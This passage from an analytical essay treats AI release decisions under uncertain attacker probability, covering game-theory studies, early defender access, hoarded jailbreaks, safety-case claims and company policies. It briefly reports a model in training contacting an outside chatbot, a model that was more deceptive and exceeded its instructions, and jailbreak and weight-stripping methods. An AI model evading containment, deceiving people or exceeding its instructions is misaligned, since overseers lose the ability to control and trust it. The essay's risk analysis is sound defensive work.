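The numbers are doubtful. Many are the paper's own estimates, and both plans use SHA-256 40% of the time, although it is a one-way function that can't encrypt a message for someone else to read. The model also measures budgets in exponents, so that 12 stands for 2¹² computing steps, but it adds these exponents when an attacker combines methods. Two attacks of 2¹² steps each therefore count as 24, or 2²⁴ steps, when together they need only 2¹³. This makes attackers with a given budget look weaker than they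 are.

An AI developer could still use the same structure, listing the budgets and the attacker's best response to each form of release. Mixing the options would be harder to justify, because the organisation in the model uses its algorithms on many separate targets and a breach of one leaves the others intact. Someone attacking through an AI model may need only one account.

### The cost of misjudging the attacker

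All these games assume that the attacker studies the defences and responds well. Some attackers don't, and critics argue that game theory overstates how much terrorists know and calculate. But risk analysis that ignores how attackers adapt may overestimate how well defences work.

In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) compare the two mistakes. In their model, the US government divides $675 million among 47 urban areas. A strategic attacker sees the spending and strikes wherever the expected damage is greatest, while a non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities.

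In one case, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. A government that plans for this attacker spends everything on those two cities and reduces the expected property loss to about $7.5 million. But a strategic attacker would strike San Francisco, which is unprotected, and cause an expected loss of $57 million. If the government plans for a strategic attacker, it protects six areas and expects to lose about $21 million to either attacker.

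Wrongly assuming that the attacker will adapt therefore costs about $13 million, compared with about $36 million for wrongly assuming that the attacker won't. Planning for a strategic attacker is better unless the chance of a non-strategic one is above 73%. That was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's 12 main cases. It fell to 58% when they varied the budget, and they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases.

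Overestimating what an attacker knows can do more harm than underestimating it. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained two programs to defend a simulated network of 50 computers against ransomware. They trained one against an attacker that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw.

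In tests against both kinds of attacker, the program that had prepared for the better-informed kind did worse on average. It overreacted to false alarms and reset a computer, the most expensive response, 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the other program.

Part of the difference probably came from the training method. The pessimistic program learned to lose by less instead of finding a way to win, and it did even worse in longer training runs. A planner who could calculate the true worst-case plan wouldn't have this problem. But Galinkin and colleagues give a good reason to count the harm from false alarms, which for an AI developer includes turning away hospitals and security researchers.

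The two studies are compatible because they test different assumptions. A developer can reasonably assume that a highly capable attacker will notice how the capability is released and adapt to it, without assuming that the attacker knows every detail of the user checks.

### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat AI release as a Stackelberg game. The leader is an AI company with a new model that can find software flaws. The company can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders a number of weeks before the public release. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same flaws.

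The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance that a step succeeds.

A step with a weekly success rate of 25% takes four weeks on average, and adding up the average times for all the steps gives the expected time for each side. The table uses the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model and Claude Mythos Preview as the newer one.

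| Who has the newer model | Weeks until the defender sends out a patch | Weeks until the attacker can exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both sides | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Only the defender | 10.2 | 11.7 |

If both sides get the newer model, both work faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender gets it, the defender leads by an average of 1.5 weeks. These averages leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch, which the full game includes.

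In the full game, the defender's result improves only from −13.8 to −13.2 when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. A result of −1 is the damage from one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. When only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the result is −9.5. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the model is.

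The company also loses something for each week it delays the public release. If that loss is 0.05 units and there are two flaws to fix, its best choice is to give only defenders access to the model for the first 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's result by 3.5 units, while the company loses 1.2 units from the delay. It also does better than withholding the model from everyone, which incurs the full loss from delay but gives defenders no advantage.

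The figure of 24 weeks is much less reliable than the preference for early access. No public data existed on the losses from delay, so the paper uses one of several tested values, taken from the middle of the range in which the choice wasn't obvious. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

The success rates are also estimates. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, produced them from test results. When the rates were varied to reflect the disagreement among these simulated experts, early access was still the best choice in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview and at least 80% for three earlier models. But the five copies may all make the same mistake, which their disagreement wouldn't reveal.

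Other assumptions make the defender look stronger than a real one. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. The game also has only one defender, who receives the new model immediately, while a real early-access programme excludes most organisations. The game leaves out rival companies, whose releases could end the head start early.

The most important assumption for a decision about highly capable attackers is that no attacker gets the new model during the head start, meaning that exposure in the running example is zero. An attacker with a stolen account would move the race from the bottom row of the table to the middle row, where the attacker is about three weeks ahead. The conclusion that early access is better therefore depends on the same user checks as vetted access.

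Defenders also need a way to use the extra time. Software companies can patch flaws within weeks, and Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox. A few months' warning might help far less against a biological attack, because there may be no equivalent of a patch.

In the running example, full release would attract attackers who raise q from 0.5% to 2%. Suppose the developer instead gives defenders a head start by offering vetted access for half a year before releasing the model to everyone. A full year of vetted access yields 35 units, so the first half-year yields 17.5. If defenders have fixed enough by then to lower q under full release to 0.4%, the second half-year yields 30, for a total of 47.5, which is better than a full year of vetted access. If q is still 2%, the second half-year loses 50 and the total is −32.5.

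The break-even probability for opening the model is still 0.65%. The developer therefore needs evidence that defenders' work has brought q below that level before it ends the head start, even if the planned number of weeks has passed.

### Attackers who can wait

A lack of attacks may not show the developer that highly capable attackers are absent, because an attacker who has found a way past a model's safeguards may have good reason not to use it yet. Using the method could reveal it to the developer, who can then block it. If a more capable model is coming, the same method might also achieve much more later.

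*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that attackers have more reason to save a jailbreak for later when models improve quickly and jailbreaks keep working for a long time. Waiting is also risky, because the developer may fix the weakness or someone else may find and report it. The post considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. It adds that other skilled groups may not have started looking for them, because current models are still too weak to be useful to those groups.

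A simple calculation shows how much this possibility weakens the evidence from quiet months. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a capable attacker exists, and that such an attacker would have a 20% chance of making a visible attempt each month. Six quiet months would then be fairly reassuring. An active attacker would stay hidden that long only 26% of the time, so the developer's estimate of the chance that one exists would fall from 50% to 21%.

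If an attacker would certainly wait for the next model, six quiet months are equally likely whether or not an attacker exists, so the probability that one exists stays at 50%. If the developer thinks an attacker is as likely to wait as to act, that probability falls only to 39%.

Months without observed misuse are still useful evidence about fraudsters and other ordinary misusers, who have less reason to hold back. They don't show that a more capable attacker is waiting. For highly capable attackers, the developer can learn more from testing its own safeguards and user checks, because the results don't depend on when an attacker chooses to act. The developer should also be careful about using a lack of observed misuse of an older model to support releasing a stronger one, since the stronger model may be what the attacker was waiting for.

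## Writing the result into a safety case and revising it

After choosing a form of release, a developer has to justify it to people who took no part in the decision. A safety case does this by breaking a main claim into smaller ones. The usual main claim depends on the probability of an attack, so a developer who doesn't know that probability needs a different main claim.

### A main claim without a probability

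The main claim in the novice-only safety case discussed earlier is that the AI assistant doesn't cause expected harm above a threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this harm in deaths or financial damage per year. Expected harm is an average, so the developer can't calculate it without probabilities.

The developer can keep the threshold by claiming that expected harm stays below T for every q in the range. In the running example, attacks under vetted access cause an average loss of 1,000q units, which is at most 50 if q is between 0 and 5%. The developer can therefore make the claim if T is above 50. If T is 20, the claim holds only for q below 2%.

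A developer who used minimax regret also has to state the range, the rule and the options. In the running example, the main claim could be:

*For any attack probability from 0 to 5%, vetted access yields on average at most 60 units a year less than the best of full release, vetted access and withholding. It adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of the large loss.*

The second sentence is needed because the option with the smallest regret could still break a regulator's limit on expected harm.

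The developer should also explain the choice of rule and admit that the worst-case rule favours withholding over this range. The developer might prefer minimax regret partly because withholding would stop defenders from using the model to fix flaws, and the worst-case rule can leave out that loss. A regulator who finds a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin unacceptable will still reject the release, but both sides will then know what they disagree about.

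### A claim tree for vetted access

Five smaller claims support the main one.

- C0: The main claim above holds for the next six months.
  - C1: No realistic attacker would push q above 5%. *Evidence:* the list of attacker types, the reasoning behind each value of q, and the results of a separate team's search for missing types.
  - C2: The developer compared all the serious options. *Evidence:* each option's payoffs over the whole range, including attacks that defenders could have prevented with the model, and a reason for leaving out any other option.
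  - C3: Exposure is at most 10%. *Evidence:* tests in which hired impostors apply for access or try to take over real accounts.
  - C4: A successful attack would cause a loss of at most 10,000 units. *Evidence:* detailed attack scenarios, and loss estimates from outside specialists.
  - C5: The developer can withdraw access before an attacker finishes. *Evidence:* timed drills that run from the first warning to the cut-off, and proof that no customer holds a copy of the model.

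C1 is the hardest to support, and developers may be tempted to leave it unstated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets a useful precedent for stating such claims explicitly. It argues that the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, is low. One of its numbered claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so a reviewer can challenge that claim directly.

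C1, C3 and C4 share one safety margin. Multiplying the upper bound for q by the exposure and the loss gives 5% × 10% × 10,000 = 50 units. Under minimax regret, vetted access remains better than withholding until this product reaches 140. Any one of the three numbers could therefore be up to 2.8 times as large without changing the choice, if the other two stayed the same. But if all three were 50% higher, the product would be about 169 and the developer should withhold the model. A reviewer who checks the claims one at a time could miss this combined effect.

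C3 is the easiest to test. If 29 hired impostors apply and the checks stop them all, the developer can rule out a pass rate of 10% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. But an attacker may apply more than once. With a pass rate of 10%, an attacker who makes ten independent applications has a 65% chance of getting in. To keep that chance at 10%, the pass rate for one application has to be about 1%, and showing this would take about 285 test applications with none getting through. Getting better at spotting repeat applicants may be cheaper than running that many tests.

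For C5, the developer has to time the whole response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an OpenAI model in training found a way to contact an outside chatbot in September. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that figure doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order.

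### A reviewer's checklist

A developer can steer the result even when every calculation is correct. These are five common ways to do so, illustrated with the running example.

| Fault | Sign of it | How it can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the rule after seeing the result | The choice of rule has no date, or the developer used a different rule for its last model | With a range of 0 to 5%, the worst-case rule favours withholding and minimax regret favours vetted access |
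| The upper bound is just below the point where the choice changes | The bound is oddly precise, and the evidence would support a slightly higher one equally well | Under the worst-case rule, 3.9% leads to vetted access and 4.1% to withholding |
| The developer left out an option | The comparison has only two options, with nothing between them | With a range of 0 to 1.5%, minimax regret favours full release over withholding, but vetted access over both |
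| The developer ignored forgone benefits | Withholding has no disadvantages in any state, and nobody asked defenders how they would use the model | Withholding gives up 100 units a year if q is 0 |
| The developer assumed the exposure | Exposure is a round number with no test behind it, and is the same for every attacker | With a range of 0 to 5%, minimax regret favours withholding once exposure is above 28% |

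These faults can also make a decision too cautious. A company that wants to keep a model for its own use could set the upper bound just above 4% and cite the worst-case rule.

The developer can guard against the first fault by giving the reviewer the rule, the range and the list of options before calculating any payoffs. To guard against the second, the reviewer can ask the developer what kind of attacker would push q slightly above the bound, and why that attacker is unrealistic. If the developer has no answer, the reviewer should treat the decision as unsettled.

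The reviewer also needs access to the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of Anthropic's safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the company's new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, reports that four outside organisations are evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this kind of access could also run the impostor tests for C3.

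### When to revise the case

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on advanced AI, includes a useful requirement. When OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable, it also has to record the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. For vetted access in the running example, the developer could list these:

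- New evidence about attackers or the model's abilities raises the upper bound for q above 14%, which would favour withholding.
- A test puts exposure above 28%, which would also favour withholding.
- A rival releases an equally capable model, so that this one adds little danger. If the upper bound falls below 1.33%, minimax regret favours full release.
- The six months end.

A developer has to act before reaching a limit because changes take time. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case needs up to a month to correct a problem, so it forecasts the risk at least a month ahead. If exposure were rising by five percentage points a month, a developer with the same response time would have to act at 23% instead of 28%.

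The third condition is easy to forget. If the conditions include only reasons to restrict access and none to open it, vetted access could continue after the danger that justified it has passed.

### Released weights and revocable access

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a developer who publishes the weights can't take them back. Users can also remove a model's safety training with little loss of performance, so a model that seems safe today may become dangerous as people get better at doing this.

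For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues allow the exposure of released weights to be greater than 1, meaning that they are more dangerous than public access through the developer's servers. If the exposure were 1.5 in the running example, publishing the weights would be worse than withholding once q was above 0.67%, compared with 1% for ordinary full release.

The larger difference appears over time. Suppose q is either 0 or 5%, and the developer will find out which after one year. The table shows total payoffs over five years, with the exposure of released weights set to just 1 so that permanence is the only difference.

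| Plan | Payoff if q is 0 | Payoff if q is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 500 | −2,000 | 2,000 |
| Full release through the developer's servers, then the best option | 500 | −400 | 400 |
| Vetted access for a year, then the best option | 440 | −10 | 60 |
| Withhold for a year, then the best option | 400 | 0 | 100 |

A developer who keeps control of the model can stop offering it after one bad year, but one who has published the weights bears the average loss for all five years unless the model becomes obsolete first.

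This advantage depends on the developer learning in the first year that q is 5%. If it never finds out, it has no reason to withdraw the model, and full release through its own servers also loses 2,000 units. The developer would learn little from a year without attacks, as earlier sections explained, so it should plan other ways to learn, such as regular tests of the user checks and contact with intelligence agencies. Withdrawal also can't undo what an attacker has already done with the model, such as finding a flaw or writing a plan.

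### What waiting is worth

The same figures can help the developer decide whether to wait a year under vetted access before opening the model to everyone. Waiting gives up 60 units if q turns out to be 0, but if q turns out to be 5%, it saves 390 units compared with an immediate full release that the developer can withdraw, and 1,990 compared with publishing the weights.

On average, waiting is therefore better than a revocable release if the chance that q is 5% is above about 13%, and better than publishing the weights if that chance is above about 3%. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate. It only has to judge whether anyone can credibly put the chance below 3%, which would be hard for a new and dangerous capability.

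Delaying a release becomes less valuable as other models catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Rescorla notes that the best models with public weights are Chinese, and that Chinese models have been six months to a year behind the leading closed models. A developer who delays release for two years may spend the second year withholding something that attackers can already get elsewhere. The developer should therefore state in the safety case what defenders will do with the extra time and when a comparable open model is likely to appear.

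### What company rules and laws require

OpenAI applies something like the worst-case rule to one part of its decisions, and Anthropic's preparations imply similar reasoning. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm. Two US state laws define a level of harm but give no rule for unknown probabilities.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and from biological and other weapons. It then applies safety margins and doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable probability. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. This caution about a model's capabilities doesn't address uncertainty about who will use it.

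The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal safety policy, has a similar gap. Under it, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and people who disagree about q could easily disagree about what is sufficient. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

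Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy sets its cyber threshold at "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This comparison is sensible, and the running example defines q the same way. But the threshold is hard to apply to highly capable attackers, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is, and for them that probability is unknown.

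Anthropic had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the companies in July 2026. An earlier version of its policy had listed cyber risk but deferred setting a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets out what the company's risk reports should contain and how outsiders should review them.

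Some of Anthropic's testing prepares for unknown attackers. In February the company said it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate, including large state-sponsored teams. It set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it tested on its safeguards against biological weapons.

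Preparing for strong attackers without considering how likely they are is close to worst-case reasoning. If a system withstands hundreds of bounty hunters, that is good evidence about its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the system could withstand a state agency, and state agencies won't take part in a test.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to address catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 applies the damage figure to a single incident, so it is a threshold for the size of one attack, not a limit on average yearly losses. If one unit in the running example were worth $1 million, the large loss would be $10 billion, ten times that threshold.

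A company can therefore know that an attack would be large enough to count under the law, but not whether the law treats the risk as serious enough. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, covers "foreseeable and material" risks. "Material", like Tokson's "nontrivial", doesn't specify how likely a highly capable attacker has to be for the risk to qualify.

### Release decisions in 2026

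Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This reasoning does not require an estimate of the probability of attack, and it resembles the head-start game in the previous section. No published cyber threshold required the restriction, so Anthropic relied on its own judgement.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, reports that the US government put export controls on Claude Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public in June, and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures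 could keep up.

In September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards before release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Later that month, the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

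The second decision was about the model's own behavior, not attackers. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did badly in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI could observe these faults before release, but it can't observe an unknown attacker, so the decision is a weak precedent for the problem here. Jackson approves of the result but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. That concern is stronger when the decision depends on a range and a rule that the company chose.

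OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, but its published guidelines apply them to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

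OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the checks to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before outsiders can use it. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence slows releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company also counts vetted access as a protection and offers stronger cyber and biology tools only to approved defenders and researchers. These reviews could easily include a claim tree like the one above, but the company would still have to decide what to do when the evidence about attackers runs out.

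### The gap between internal and public models

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's public release can make the world less safe. During the delay, the company can keep using the model to build a more powerful one. If that process produces an AI with harmful goals, or gives a few people great power, the damage may begin long before any public release. Meanwhile, governments and the public know less about what AI can do, and outside safety researchers have weaker models to work with. It therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

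Vetted access only partly addresses this objection, because the post says that a limited release to partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. But the post accepts that delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term, and calls the effect over one to five years unclear. Its view that Mythos should have been released soon after training depends on the judgement that models at that level posed little catastrophic risk.

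A developer can count the gap as a loss under both vetted access and withholding. With a range of 0 to 5%, that loss would have to exceed 170 units a year, more than the whole yearly benefit of releasing the model, before full release became the minimax-regret choice. The objection is stronger when the upper bound is lower. With a range of 0 to 2%, any loss above 30 units a year would be enough.

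The developer could also consider withholding the model from the public and limiting its use inside the company. Anthropic seems to accept part of the argument. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap said policies against dangerous releases may need to be combined with measures on the pace of development. A safety case that covers only public release would miss the dangers of internal use, so the case should at least state what the company will do with the model while it is withheld.

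### Whether safeguards can stop skilled users

Rescorla argues that it isn't practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI models. Safeguards on models that run on a company's servers are only modestly effective, and some jailbreaks are as simple as rewriting a request as a poem. Skilled users can also remove the safeguards from open models. Rescorla recommends concentrating on limiting the harm from misuse.

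Amodei (2026) puts more weight on developers' choices, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. Both views can be right about different attackers, so a developer should not reduce q for a highly capable attacker just because the safeguards stopped novices.

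Rescorla's point about open models can support either release or restriction, depending on what those models can already do. If an open model already gives attackers the same help, releasing another adds little danger, so q is close to 0 and full release may be reasonable. If open models can't yet do the dangerous task, attackers could still gain from the new one, and the developer has more reason to control who can use it. The developer can check this by running the same capability tests on the best open models.

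User checks can fail too, so Rescorla's advice to limit the harm is useful even under vetted access. Suppose faster patching and better emergency plans cut the loss per attack from 10,000 units to 5,000. With q between 0 and 5%, the worst average payoff of vetted access would rise from −10 to 15. Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret would then favour vetted access, so the developer would no longer have to defend choosing minimax regret.
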